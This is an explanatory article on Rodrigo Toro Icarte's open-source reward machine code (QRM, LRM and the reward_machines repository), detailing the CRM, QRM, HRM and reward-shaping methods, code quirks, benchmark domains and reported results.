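# Rodrigo Toro Icarte's open-source reward machine code and its use by other researchers

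## Reward machines and the three code releases

A reward machine (RM) is a finite-state machine that defines what a reinforcement learning agent earns reward for. It takes in high-level events, such as the agent arriving at a coffee machine, and outputs rewards that can depend on what happened earlier. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) proposed the idea in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. Toro Icarte was then a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, and he and his co-authors published code with three lines of work. They put the first two packages, QRM (2018) and LRM (2019), on Bitbucket. The third, reward_machines, is on GitHub and accompanies a 2022 article in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR).

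### Rewards that depend on history

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. Its situation is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩. S is the set of environment states and A is the set of actions. r(s, a, s′) is the reward for a step from s to s′, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of that step, and γ is a discount factor that makes later reward count for less. The agent does not know p or r at the start. It looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

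Q-learning does this with a table. Each entry q(s, a) estimates the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step the algorithm moves the entry a fraction α of the way towards the target

r(s, a, s′) + γ · max over a′ of q(s′, a′).

The target uses the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy from experience that a different policy generated. Most of what follows depends on this property. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network can replace it, as in deep Q-networks (DQN) and double DQN (DDQN), a refinement that is less prone to overestimating values. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is an off-policy method for continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint.

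All of these methods assume that the reward for a step depends only on that step, which isn't true of many ordinary tasks. Toro Icarte and his co-authors' running example is a small office, laid out as a grid in which the agent moves in four directions. Some cells hold coffee, mail, an office or a decoration, and the agent breaks a decoration by stepping on it. The task is to bring coffee to the office without stepping on a decoration.

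Suppose the state is just the agent's cell. Walking into the office should earn 1 with coffee in hand and 0 without it, but s, a and s′ are identical in the two cases, so Q-learning learns a single value that mixes the two. Worse, in the corridor between coffee and office the agent has to walk one way before it has the coffee and the other way afterwards, but a policy that depends only on the cell is the same for both trips.

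A programmer could fix this by adding a "has coffee" flag to the state. An RM is a systematic version of that flag that also lets the learning algorithm see the logic behind it. As Toro Icarte and his coauthors pointed out in 2018, somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide its logic from the agent.

### The formal definition

The current definition comes from Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, the article that JAIR published in 2022. Let P be a set of propositional symbols, one for each high-level event that matters, and let 2^P be the set of all subsets of P. A reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, where

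- U is a finite set of states and u₀ ∈ U is the initial one;
- F is a finite set of terminal states, separate from U (empty for a task that never ends);
- δᵤ : U × 2^P → U ∪ F is the state-transition function, which gives the next RM state from the current one and the events that are now true;
- δᵣ : U → [S × A × S → ℝ] is the state-reward function, which assigns a whole reward function to each RM state.

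Many tasks need less than this. In a *simple* reward machine δᵣ maps an RM state and a set of events straight to a number. The coffee task is of this kind:

| RM state | True after the step | Next RM state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | neither coffee nor decoration | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | terminal | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | neither office nor decoration | u₁ | 0 |
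| u₁ | office, no decoration | terminal | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | terminal | 0 |

If the agent enters the office before reaching the coffee, it stays in u₀ and gets no reward. Entering the office after reaching the coffee gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

The labelling function, L : S × A × S → 2^P, determines which events are true. In the office it returns {office} when the agent lands on the office cell, {coffee} on a coffee cell, and so on. The user supplies L along with the machine. The methods assume L is always right, which Toro Icarte and colleagues concede is unrealistic for many real problems. If a detector sometimes fails, it is unclear which state the machine should move to. Providing an accurate L is trivial in a gridworld, but it could be most of the work on a robot with a camera.

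With L, the agent can treat the pair ⟨s, u⟩ of environment state and RM state as its state. When it takes action a and moves from s to s′, the RM moves to u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)) and the agent receives δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′). The transition probability from ⟨s, u⟩ to ⟨s′, u′⟩ is p(s′ | s, a) for that u′ and zero for every other. In this product MDP, the reward no longer depends on history, and any policy earns the same expected return as in the original task. Any standard algorithm can therefore run on it unchanged. Q-learning stores q(s, u, a) instead of q(s, a), which doubles the size of the table for the coffee task. The JAIR experiments use ordinary learning on these pairs, with no other use of the RM, as the cross-product baseline.

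The baseline does not use the fact that δᵤ and δᵣ are known. When the agent reaches the office without coffee, it earns nothing, but the machine implies that the same step from u₁ would have earned 1. An off-policy learner can train on that imagined step as well as on the real one. QRM (Q-learning for reward machines) and CRM (counterfactual experiences for reward machines) both use this method.

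An RM with one state can express any reward that depends only on the current step. With more states, it can also express rewards that depend on history, provided that a finite set of regular expressions can tell the relevant histories apart. For example, it can reward an agent for getting coffee and mail in either order and then going to the office. It cannot express a reward that depends on an unlimited count of past visits to a cell, because it has a finite number of states.

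The papers give two versions of the definition. The 2018 version has no terminal states, δᵣ attaches a reward function to each transition between RM states, and L depends only on the state the agent has reached. The coffee machine then needs four ordinary states, two of them dead ends, one for a broken decoration and one for a finished delivery. The later version replaces this Mealy machine with a Moore machine, which Toro Icarte and his coauthors regard as equally expressive and simpler. The difference can confuse someone who checks a machine file against the wrong paper.

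### The two Bitbucket packages

Toro Icarte released QRM (`RToroIcarte/qrm`) with the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper he wrote with Toryn Klassen, Richard Valenzano and his doctoral supervisor, Sheila McIlraith. Its central algorithm learns a separate value function for each RM state and updates all of them after every step. The deep version replaces each table with a DDQN network, which Toro Icarte and colleagues based on OpenAI Baselines, a public collection of reinforcement learning implementations. The repository also includes the tasks, encoded as reward machines. The paper's supplement lists 24 of them: four for the office, ten for a Minecraft-like crafting grid and ten for a "water world" of moving coloured balls. These files may be more useful than the learning code to someone building a benchmark.

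A year later, in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2019) dropped the assumption that a person writes the machine. Their method, LRM (learning reward machines), infers it from recorded experience. The agent sees only the room it is in and uses the machine as its memory of the rest. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, and added Ethan Waldie and Margarita Castro to the four coauthors from the ICML paper. Its code is in the second Bitbucket repository, `RToroIcarte/lrm`.

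The user still has to supply the labelling function, so LRM removes only part of the manual work. QRM is still the better choice when the reward machine is known and the agent can see the whole state. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Valenzano and colleagues, 2021) later extended the study.

### The GitHub rewrite

The JAIR article has the same four authors as the ICML paper, and its code is a new implementation at `RodrigoToroIcarte/reward_machines`. The repository contains the environments, the raw experimental results, the cross-product baseline and three methods that improve on it: CRM, HRM and automated reward shaping (RS). HRM (hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines) learns a sub-policy for each RM transition, and RS computes extra reward from the machine to guide the agent. The implementations use tabular Q-learning, DDQN and DDPG.

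QRM is missing from that list. Toro Icarte and colleagues went back to the Bitbucket code to produce the QRM results for the JAIR article. The omission makes little difference with tables, where QRM and CRM perform identical updates and CRM can stand in for QRM. With neural networks, however, QRM trains a separate network for each RM state, while CRM trains one network for all of them. There is also no DDPG version of QRM, because Toro Icarte and colleagues found it unclear how to combine the two. Researchers who report deep QRM results but cite only the GitHub repository have quite possibly run CRM, so it is worth checking which algorithm they used.

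The authors rewrote their working code partly for compatibility and partly for simplicity. The new version follows the OpenAI Gym API, a common interface between learning algorithms and environments, which they hoped would make further research easier. They describe deep QRM, with its many networks, as fairly complex to implement, whereas CRM only adds extra entries to the store of past experience that DQN and DDPG already sample from.

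In the 2018 ICML paper the agent always learned several tasks at once, and some readers concluded that QRM worked only in that setting, so the JAIR article also includes single-task experiments. It develops the earlier paper's hierarchical baseline into a method of its own, HRM, which derives its sub-policies from the reward machine instead of using hand-picked ones.

### Upkeep

As of July 2026, Toro Icarte's personal page listed code for the ICML, NeurIPS and JAIR papers. However, the newest publications on the page were from 2022, and it described him as a doctoral student in Toronto, although the JAIR article gives his affiliation as the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile. The page is good evidence of where the authors put their code, but very weak evidence that anyone maintains it.

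In June 2024, the GitHub repository had 28 forks, which are copies that users make under their own accounts. Forks are a poor measure of use because anyone can download the code without making one, and the count excludes the Bitbucket packages.

The code relies on older libraries. *rm_environment.py*, the file that attaches reward machines to an environment, imports the original `gym` package, and as of June 2024 it still unpacked four values from each call to the environment's `step` function. Gym switched to five in version 0.26, in 2022, and its successor Gymnasium kept the change. New users will therefore probably need to install an older Gym or edit the wrappers. The deep learning methods also depend on TensorFlow and build on OpenAI Baselines, which ties them to software of the same period. Anyone who plans to redistribute a modified copy should first check the repository for a licence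 file, because public code without a licence remains under its authors' copyright.

### What a reward machine leaves unsolved

Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that writing a reward function as a reward machine does not fix a badly specified reward. If a designer forgets to penalise some unwanted change to the environment, the agent will learn a policy that is optimal for the specification but harmful in practice. It may also find unintended ways of collecting reward. "Reward machines in general do not address this problem," they write, though they think RMs may make it easier to specify behaviour that unfolds over time.

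The coffee task shows that the reward machine format gives little protection against hazards the designer leaves out. The agent avoids decorations because someone defined an event for them and made it lead to a terminal state with no reward. If a sleeping dog lay in the corridor and had no event of its own, the machine would still give a reward of 1 for a delivery that went straight over it. CRM would not help, since it only lets the agent learn the optimal policy for the written reward from fewer steps. Reward shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, so any mistakes in them remain.

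Toro Icarte has worked on side effects separately. In *Be Considerate* (2022), Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen, Toro Icarte and McIlraith add a term to the agent's reward for the future returns that others in the environment can expect.

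## Setting up a task and choosing a learning method in the code

To run a task with the GitHub code, a user needs an environment that can report high-level events and a text file that describes the reward machine. *rm_environment.py* joins the two with wrapper classes, which add code around an ordinary Gym environment. The user wraps the environment in `RewardMachineEnv` for every method, then adds `RewardMachineWrapper` on top for CRM and reward shaping, or `HierarchicalRMWrapper` for HRM.

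### Connecting the environment and the machine

The environment has to implement one extra function, `get_events`, which returns the propositions that currently hold. It serves as the labelling function L, but L takes the old state, the action and the new state, while the wrapper calls `get_events` with no arguments after each step. The environment therefore has to remember the agent's last action if an event depends on it (pressing a button, say, as opposed to standing beside it). The wrapper also doesn't call `get_events` when an episode starts, so an agent that begins on a coffee cell starts without coffee and gets it only if a later step ends on a coffee cell.

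The code reads reward machines from a list of file paths, with one machine per file. Some descendants of the older QRM code work in much the same way. Xu, Wu and colleagues modified that code into a package called *JIRP LRM*, which stores its machines in numbered text files. They change the task by editing an index in another file.

`RewardMachineEnv` appends the current RM state to the agent's observation as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1. In the coffee task, the agent sees (1, 0) before it has coffee, (0, 1) afterwards and (0, 0) once the episode is over. If the user loads several machines, the vector has one entry for each non-terminal state of each machine, so it identifies the task as well as the stage. The wrapper takes its numerical bounds from the first entry of the environment's observation, which must therefore be a flat vector of numbers. Users with camera images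 or a single discrete state number need to convert them first.

After each step, the wrapper passes the events to the machine and returns the machine's reward, discarding the environment's reward. Any part of the old reward worth keeping, such as a penalty for large forces on a robot's joints, has to go into the machine. In the formal definition, an RM state can hold any function of s, a and s′, but the code gives the machine only the events and Gym's `info` dictionary, so the data for such a penalty has to be in `info`.

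An episode ends when the machine or the environment reaches a terminal state. Each call to `reset` moves to the next machine in the list, returning to the first after the last, so an extra call skips a task. For single-task learning, the user supplies a list with one file.

Running a standard learning algorithm on `RewardMachineEnv` gives the cross-product baseline. It is easy to run this baseline by accident when trying to use CRM, because `RewardMachineWrapper` with CRM switched on returns the same observations and rewards as `RewardMachineEnv`. The wrapper puts the extra experiences in `info["crm-experience"]`, and an off-the-shelf learner that does not read that field will not learn from them.

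### CRM: one step, several experiences

From a real step from s to s′ under action a, CRM creates one experience for each RM state ū:

⟨s, ū, a, δᵣ(ū)(s, a, s′), s′, δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′))⟩.

Tabular Q-learning then updates q(s, ū, a) for each experience using its usual rule, except that the target is just the reward when the experience ends in a terminal state.

Suppose the agent is in the corridor beside the office, has no coffee, and walks in. Toro Icarte and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.5, a discount factor of 0.9 and initial values of 2 in their gridworld experiments. With those settings, and no earlier updates to the entries involved, the two updates are:

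- *Real, in u₀.* The reward is 0 and the machine stays in u₀, where the best next value is still 2. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the entry moves from 2 to 2 + 0.5 × (1.8 − 2) = 1.9.
- *Counterfactual, in u₁.* With coffee in hand the same step would have earned 1 and ended the episode. The target is 1, and the entry moves from 2 to 2 + 0.5 × (1 − 2) = 1.5.

The baseline makes only the update to 1.9. It leaves the u₁ entry at 2 until the agent actually arrives with coffee.

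The better action has the lower number here because the initial value of 2 is deliberately too high. No policy can earn more than 1 in this task, and starting with inflated values makes the agent try every action until experience brings them down. Further visits lower the u₁ entry to 1.25, then 1.125, and on towards its correct value of 1. Walking into a wall and then into the office is worth only 0.9, so the agent ends up preferring the direct route, and CRM lets it learn this before it has ever found the coffee.

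Tabular Q-learning with CRM converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Q-learning requires each experience to follow the true transition probabilities, and CRM's invented experiences do, because the real environment produced s′ from s and a. DQN and DDPG have no such guarantee, with or without CRM.

CRM makes one update per RM state at every step, while the baseline makes one in total. When the user loads several tasks, CRM generates experiences for every state of every machine. In the deep versions, Toro Icarte and colleagues increased the training batch size in proportion to the number of RM states, and in the water world they did the same with the replay buffer (the store of past experience). Adding CRM to a learner without changing the batch size therefore doesn't reproduce their experiment.

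CRM is most useful when the agent is likely to reach one stage's goal by chance while pursuing another's. If it has to pass a row of checkpoints in order, it won't reach the fifth while still looking for the second, so the extra experiences contain little new information.

#### The filter in the code

The published algorithm uses every RM state at every step, but the code skips some. After each step, the code records which RM states the machine could have moved to from any starting state. On the next step, it keeps only the experiences that begin in one of those states, always including the real experience.

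When the agent steps onto the coffee cell, both u₀ and u₁ lead to u₁, so the recorded set contains only u₁. On the next step, the code leaves out the "no coffee" experience, which is sensible because an agent that has just stepped onto the coffee cell must have coffee. But the code rebuilds the set from all RM states each time, including those it has just skipped. Once the agent is back on a plain corridor cell, u₀ leads to u₀ again, and the step after that produces both experiences.

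In the coffee task, this does not change the final policy. The published version only makes a few updates for combinations that cannot arise. With a neural network, the filter also keeps those combinations out of the training data.

### QRM: the same updates in separate tables

QRM's update to the value function of each RM state u is as follows:

q_u(s, a) moves towards δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′) + γ · max over a′ of q_{u′}(s′, a′), where u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)).

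This splits CRM's table into a separate table for each reward machine state. The office step gives 1.9 in the table for u₀ and 1.5 in the table for u₁. The convergence guarantee is the same as CRM's.

Toro Icarte and colleagues' 2018 pseudocode can give different numbers because their machines had no terminal states at the time. A delivery leads to another ordinary state with its own value function. If that function also starts at 2, the target for the counterfactual step is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and the entry rises to 2.4 instead of falling to 1.5. The excess disappears with training because nothing further happens in the finished state, but the version still matters when checking a reimplementation step by step.

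The two methods differ in their deep form. QRM's separate networks cannot overwrite what the others have learned, but they cannot share it either, and a task with many RM states needs many networks. Toro Icarte and colleagues ran the updates in parallel to save time and suggested updating a random subset of the networks when there are too many. They also used prioritised replay, which trains more often on experiences that the networks predict badly, and set each experience's priority by the average error across all the networks. Deep QRM has no convergence guarantee.

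### HRM: one sub-policy per transition

HRM splits the task into sub-policies called *options*, and a high-level policy chooses which one to run next. Each option ⟨u, uₜ⟩ is meant to move the machine from u to uₜ. It can start only in u, and it stops when the machine leaves u or the environment ends the episode. The task of bringing both coffee and mail to the office has five options for changing the RM state and four "self-loop" options for staying in the current one. Toro Icarte and colleagues left out the self-loops in their experiments, and the code has a switch for them.

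Every real step trains all the options at once, counterfactually, as in CRM, and with the same filter. An option's reward is the machine's reward plus a bonus r⁺ if it reaches its target, or r⁻, normally zero or negative, if it fails. The option learns from that reward by ordinary Q-learning and ignores anything that happens after it stops.

The high-level policy learns once per option. If an option runs for k steps and earns r₁, …, r_k from the machine, the target is

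r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k + γᵏ · (best high-level value where the option stopped),

without the last term if the episode is over. This target belongs to the state in which the agent chose the option. The printed pseudocode overwrites that state at every step, so a reimplementation has to save it. The learner also has to restrict its choice to the list from `get_valid_options`, because the wrapper declares the options of all RM states as one action space. For continuous control, DDPG trains the options and DQN the high-level policy, whose choices are still discrete.

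HRM isn't guaranteed to find an optimal result, even with tables. For example, one coffee machine might be three steps from the agent and twelve from the office, and another five steps from the agent and four from the office. The best route uses the second machine and takes nine steps. But the coffee option gets its bonus for reaching any coffee, and discounting makes the nearer one worth more, so the option learns to use the first machine, which makes the route fifteen steps. The high-level policy can't correct this because "get coffee" is a single option, and the policy doesn't control which machine that option uses. HRM suits tasks where the quickest way to finish each stage is also a good start to the next. In those tasks, the bonuses let the agent learn long before it first completes the task.

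HRM makes one update per option at every step, plus an occasional high-level update. It usually takes more computation than CRM, since most reward machines have more transitions than states.

#### When an option pays the penalty

The printed formula for r⁻ is inconsistent with the explanation underneath it, and the code doesn't exactly match either one. The first four rows below cover options meant to change the RM state.

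| What happens on the step | Printed formula | Explanation in the text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine moves to the target uₜ | r⁺ | r⁺ | r⁺ |
| The machine stays in u and the episode continues | r⁻ | nothing | nothing |
| The machine moves to a different state | r⁻ | r⁻ | r⁻ |
| The environment ends the episode with the machine still in u | r⁻ | nothing | r⁻ |
| Self-loop option: the machine leaves u | nothing | r⁻ | r⁻ |
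| Self-loop option: the environment ends the episode with the machine still in u | nothing | nothing | r⁻ |

The gridworld experiments used r⁺ = 1 and r⁻ = 0, so the differences had no effect there. They matter when r⁻ is below zero. With r⁻ = −0.1 and coffee ten steps away, the printed formula subtracts 0.1 on each of the nine steps before the agent arrives, which penalizes the agent for taking longer. The code subtracts a penalty only if the option fails.

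Another problem is that both the formula and the code identify an option only by its two RM states. In the coffee machine in the previous section's table, delivering coffee and breaking a decoration both lead from u₁ to "terminal". The option ⟨u₁, terminal⟩ would then get 1 + 1 = 2 for a delivery and 0 + 1 = 1 for a broken decoration. At a discount of 0.9, its policy would favor breaking a decoration that is seven or more steps closer than the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid options that lead to bad endings, but *rm_environment.py* creates an option for every transition in the loaded machine except self-loops. Users who want to leave out bad endings should check how their file and the machine class represent them.

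### Reward shaping: a potential for each RM state

In the coffee task, the agent gets no reward until it delivers the coffee. Reward shaping (RS) adds intermediate rewards, based on a theorem Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999. If Φ, called the potential, is any function of the state, replacing r with r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute Φ from the machine alone. They treat the RM as a small decision problem in which the agent can make any event happen at will, and repeat this update until the values stop changing:

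v(u) ← max over σ of [δᵣ(u, σ) + γ · v(δᵤ(u, σ))],

where σ is a set of events and terminal states have value 0. The procedure is called value iteration. It works only for simple reward machines, because it has no access to environment states or actions.

For the coffee task with γ = 0.9, the best move from u₁ is to deliver at once, so v(u₁) = 1. The best move from u₀ is to get coffee, so v(u₀) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The potential is minus the value, which gives Φ(u₀) = −0.9, Φ(u₁) = −1 and Φ(terminal) = 0. The shaped rewards follow:

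| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait without coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Get coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 | 0 |
| Break a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wait with coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 | 0.1 |
| Break a decoration with coffee | 0 | 0.9 × 0 + 1 | 1.0 |
| Deliver | 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 1 | 2.0 |

"Wait" here means any step that leaves the reward machine's state unchanged, including a step towards the goal. Such steps are meant to give a slightly higher reward once the agent has coffee.

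The shaping reward of 0.9 for breaking a decoration doesn't favour breaking one, because every policy collects the same discounted total of 0.9 in shaping from the start of the task. An agent that breaks a decoration on its first step gets all of it at once. An agent that wanders forever gets 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.9² × 0.09 + …, which also adds up to 0.9. An agent that gets coffee on step four and delivers it on step ten gets 0.9 plus 0.9⁹, or about 1.29, so delivering coffee still earns more than either.

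That doesn't cover the early stages of learning, when the initial values matter a lot. If all entries start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, breaking a decoration once without coffee raises that action's entry to 0.45, while waiting one step raises its entry to only 0.045. The agent will at first favour breaking the decoration. If the entries start at 2, they become 1.45 and 1.945, and the agent keeps exploring. The theorem would also allow Φ = +v, which turns the 0.9 and 1.0 for broken decorations into penalties of the same size. Toro Icarte and his coauthors chose the minus sign to encourage progress towards completion. They acknowledge that it rewards bad endings, and explain that the theorem doesn't allow different potentials for good and bad terminal states.

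Shaping takes almost no computation. The article has one discount factor, but the constructor takes two, `gamma` for the environment and `rs_gamma` for shaping the rewards in the machine. The guarantee depends on the shaping formula using the same γ as the learner. As with CRM, the wrapper returns the unshaped reward and puts the shaped one in `info["rs-reward"]`. If CRM is also on, that entry is absent and the CRM experiences contain the shaped rewards.

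### When CRM's invented experiences are wrong

CRM assumes that the environment would have behaved the same way whatever the RM state. That holds for the coffee task, where the coffee machine is still there after the agent uses it. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* that the assumption can fail when completing a subtask changes the environment. Their example is a grid in which an agent carries boxes to a station one at a time, and each box disappears from its cell when the agent collects it.

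Suppose the agent has already collected box 1 and later walks through the cell where it was. No event occurs. CRM then creates an experience for the initial RM state, in which box 1 has not yet been collected, and records that entering the cell achieves nothing. In a real episode at that stage, the agent would have picked up the box. The false experience lowers the value of entering the cell in the initial state, where the agent needs to make that move.

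The convergence theorem doesn't cover this case if the agent observes only its position. The same s, a and s′ then sometimes produce the event "box 1" and sometimes produce no event, so there is no fixed labelling function, which the theorem assumes. For CRM to be valid, the next state and the events must depend only on what the agent observes and does, not also on the RM state.

The filter in *rm_environment.py* doesn't solve the problem, because its memory is one step long. It skips the initial RM state on the step after the agent collects the box. By the time the agent has left the cell and come back, that state is back in the set, and the filter lets the false experience through.

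One remedy is to include the remaining boxes in the observation. The invented experience then pairs an empty cell with a machine that is still waiting for the box, which never happens in the real task. This does no harm in a table, but a network would still use capacity on it. Levina and colleagues instead restrict their CRM baselines to RM states that are still reachable, so CRM adds fewer extra experiences as the agent advances through the task.

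## The test domains and the original results

Toro Icarte and his coauthors tested CRM, HRM and reward shaping in four environments: two grids, a box of moving balls and a simulated robot. The agent can observe everything it needs in these environments except the RM state. LRM has three separate grids, which the agent can only partly observe.

### Office world and craft world

Office world, the setting of the coffee task, is the authors' own and dates from the 2018 paper. The labelling function reports eight events: coffee, mail, the office, a decoration, and four marked locations called A, B, C and D. In the JAIR article, Toro Icarte and colleagues use four tasks:

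1. deliver coffee to the office;
2. deliver mail to the office;
3. patrol A, B, C and D in that order;
4. deliver both coffee and mail to the office.

An agent fails any of the listed tasks if it breaks a decoration. But the diagrams that Toro Icarte and colleagues printed in 2018 for the patrol task and the coffee-and-mail task leave out the decorations, so anyone who copies those diagrams will get easier tasks than the listed ones.

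Jacob Andreas, Dan Klein and Sergey Levine introduced craft world, a Minecraft-like grid, in 2017. The agent collects wood, grass and iron and uses them at a toolshed, a workbench or a factory, and each collection or use is an event. Andreas and his coauthors described every task as a *sketch*, a fixed sequence of subgoals. A sketch for building a bridge must specify whether the agent collects iron or wood first, though either order works. Toro Icarte and colleagues kept the ten tasks but removed unnecessary orderings from six of them.

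| Task | Steps | Freedom in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Plank | wood, toolshed | none |
| Stick | wood, workbench | none |
| Cloth | grass, factory | none |
| Rope | grass, toolshed | none |
| Bridge | iron, wood, factory | iron and wood in either order |
| Bed | wood, toolshed, grass, workbench | grass at any time before the workbench |
| Axe | wood, workbench, iron, toolshed | iron at any time before the toolshed |
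| Shears | wood, workbench, iron, workbench | iron at any time before the last step |
| Gold | iron, wood, factory, bridge | iron and wood in either order |
| Gem | wood, workbench, iron, toolshed, axe | iron at any time before the toolshed |

An agent can now pick up whichever material is nearer, so the best solution may be shorter than the original sketch allowed. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

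### Water world and HalfCheetah

Water world is an adaptation of environments by Andrej Karpathy (2015) and Szymon Sidor (2016). Coloured balls move at constant speed inside a box and bounce off its edges. The agent is a white ball that can speed up in any of four directions. Positions and velocities are real numbers, so a Q-table won't work. The events are touching a red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow ball, and there are ten tasks:

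- *Tasks 1 to 3:* red then green; blue then cyan; magenta then yellow.
- *Tasks 4 to 6:* two of those pairs, which the agent may interleave.
- *Task 7:* all three pairs.
- *Task 8:* red, green, blue and also cyan, magenta, yellow, again with interleaving.
- *Task 9:* cyan, magenta, yellow, with no other colour touched on the way.
- *Task 10:* red, green, blue, under the same strict rule.

The 2018 list by Toro Icarte and colleagues has the last two tasks in the opposite order. The JAIR article uses task 10 for its single-task experiment, so anyone repeating it with the older files should check the task's colours as well as its number.

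HalfCheetah-v3 is a standard Gym simulation of a running robot. The agent observes the robot's location and the velocities of its joints, and at each step chooses the force to apply to each of six joints. Toro Icarte and colleagues marked points along the track and wrote two new tasks. In the first, the robot runs back and forth between A and B for 1,000 steps and earns a reward of 1,000 per lap. In the second, it must reach F as soon as possible for a reward of 1,000, and the reward machine advances as the robot passes B, C, D and E. Both tasks include a small penalty for large forces, so neither uses a simple reward machine.

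### The change of metric

The 2018 paper scored each policy by its discounted reward as a fraction of the best possible. The JAIR article switched to average reward per step. To explain the change, Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a task that the best policy finishes in 100 steps and HRM in 104, with a single reward of 1 at the end.

If HRM takes 104 steps where the best route takes 100, it scores (1/104) ÷ (1/100), or 0.96, by average reward per step. By discounted reward it scores γ¹⁰⁴ ÷ γ¹⁰⁰ = γ⁴, which is 0.66 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.41 with 0.8. The discount factor has nothing to do with the route, yet it determines how much the four wasted steps lower this second score. Curves from the two papers therefore can't be plotted on the same axis, and HRM looks worse under the older metric, discounted reward.

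In office world, a score of 1 means an optimal policy, which the authors computed in advance by value iteration. In water world, they divided each score by that of the best run of any method, so a score near 1 means a method came close to the best run, which may not have been optimal.

### Which methods won

In office world, Toro Icarte and colleagues ran every method 60 times on all four tasks, switching task after each episode, and another 60 times on the coffee-and-mail task alone. CRM quickly learned to solve all four tasks optimally and was far ahead of the cross-product baseline. HRM learned faster at first but settled on worse policies. With only one task, CRM was still ahead, but by less, because it could no longer use each step to learn about other tasks.

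They repeated the comparison in craft world on ten random maps, with six runs per map. The ranking was similar, but the gap between the baseline and the other two methods was much larger. Rewards are rarer in craft world, and the authors call Q-learning alone "hopeless" there.

Water world also had ten random maps, with two runs on each, but used DDQN instead of tables. CRM did best both on all ten tasks together and on task 10 alone. HRM again started faster in the multitask runs and finished lower. CRM and deep QRM performed about equally well here, but CRM needed a larger network to match QRM. CRM's network had three layers of 1,024 units, while each QRM network had six layers of 64. That is about 2.1 million weights between hidden layers for CRM, against about 20,000 in each QRM network. CRM probably won't reproduce the published result with a network of QRM's size.

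On the first HalfCheetah task, CRM averaged nine laps over 20 runs by the end of training, and HRM averaged about six. HRM's policy ran at full speed to A or B and overshot, because each option is trained only to reach its own goal. CRM's policy slowed down before the turn. Plain DDPG was still no better than a random policy after 30 million steps, which took more than three days.

The ranking reversed on the second task, where HRM reached F in under 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable and took 120 in some runs. Toro Icarte and colleagues designed this task to suit HRM and to be hard for CRM, whose extra experiences add little on a row of checkpoints. HRM gets a bonus at each checkpoint, and running to each one as fast as possible is also close to the best way to reach F.

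These experiments are good evidence that using the reward machine's structure works better than ignoring it. They are weaker evidence about how CRM and HRM compare with other researchers' methods, because the authors tested them only against the baseline and other methods of their own.

### Where reward shaping helped

Shaping improved Q-learning and CRM in both grids. It didn't help HRM in either, and made it worse in office world. The authors aren't certain why. In further tests, shaping helped HRM slightly under some combinations of bonus and initial values but hurt it under most.

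In the multitask water world runs, shaping made every method worse. One possible reason is that shaping gives a reward for bad endings. In the grids, high initial values offset this reward, but a neural network's estimates usually start near zero. The reward for bad endings could explain only part of the result, since only two of the ten tasks have a way to fail.

Toro Icarte and colleagues conclude that shaping did not help in the continuous domains. This conclusion is hard to interpret for HalfCheetah, because the article lists shaped runs on both HalfCheetah tasks without explaining how the potentials for non-simple reward machines were obtained.

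### The cost in computing time

The extra updates in CRM and HRM take time. The authors report these averages per run:

| Domain | Tasks | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office world (seconds) | one | 2.5 | 11.9 | 16.1 |
| Office world (seconds) | four | 2.9 | 32.1 | 38.6 |
| Craft world (minutes) | one | 0.9 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Craft world (minutes) | ten | 1.3 | 49.2 | 62.4 |
| Water world (hours) | one | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
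| Water world (hours) | ten | 3.1 | 23.4 | 37.1 |
| HalfCheetah (hours) | laps | 7.7 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| HalfCheetah (hours) | reach F | 7.1 | 7.4 | 5.7 |

The grid runs used one processor core and the others one Tesla P100 GPU.

The extra computation is greatest with many tasks, because the extra experiences cover every machine. The ten water world tasks together need at least 77 non-terminal states, 26 of them for task 7. With a single task, the larger batches add little delay on the GPU.

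Where simulation is fast, the baseline should get more training steps than CRM. In multitask craft world, it could take about 38 times as many steps as CRM in the same time. The authors cite the 30-million-step DDPG run as evidence that more steps don't always fix the baseline's poor performance, but it covers only one task. On a physical robot, where each step is slow and causes wear, CRM's extra computation would matter much less.

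### How LRM chooses a machine

The running example for LRM is the *cookie domain*, in which three rooms open onto a hallway and the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room. The agent gets a reward of 1 for eating the cookie and can then press the button again. The labelling function returns the colour of the current room or hallway, whether a cookie is in view, and whether the agent has just pressed the button or eaten a cookie.

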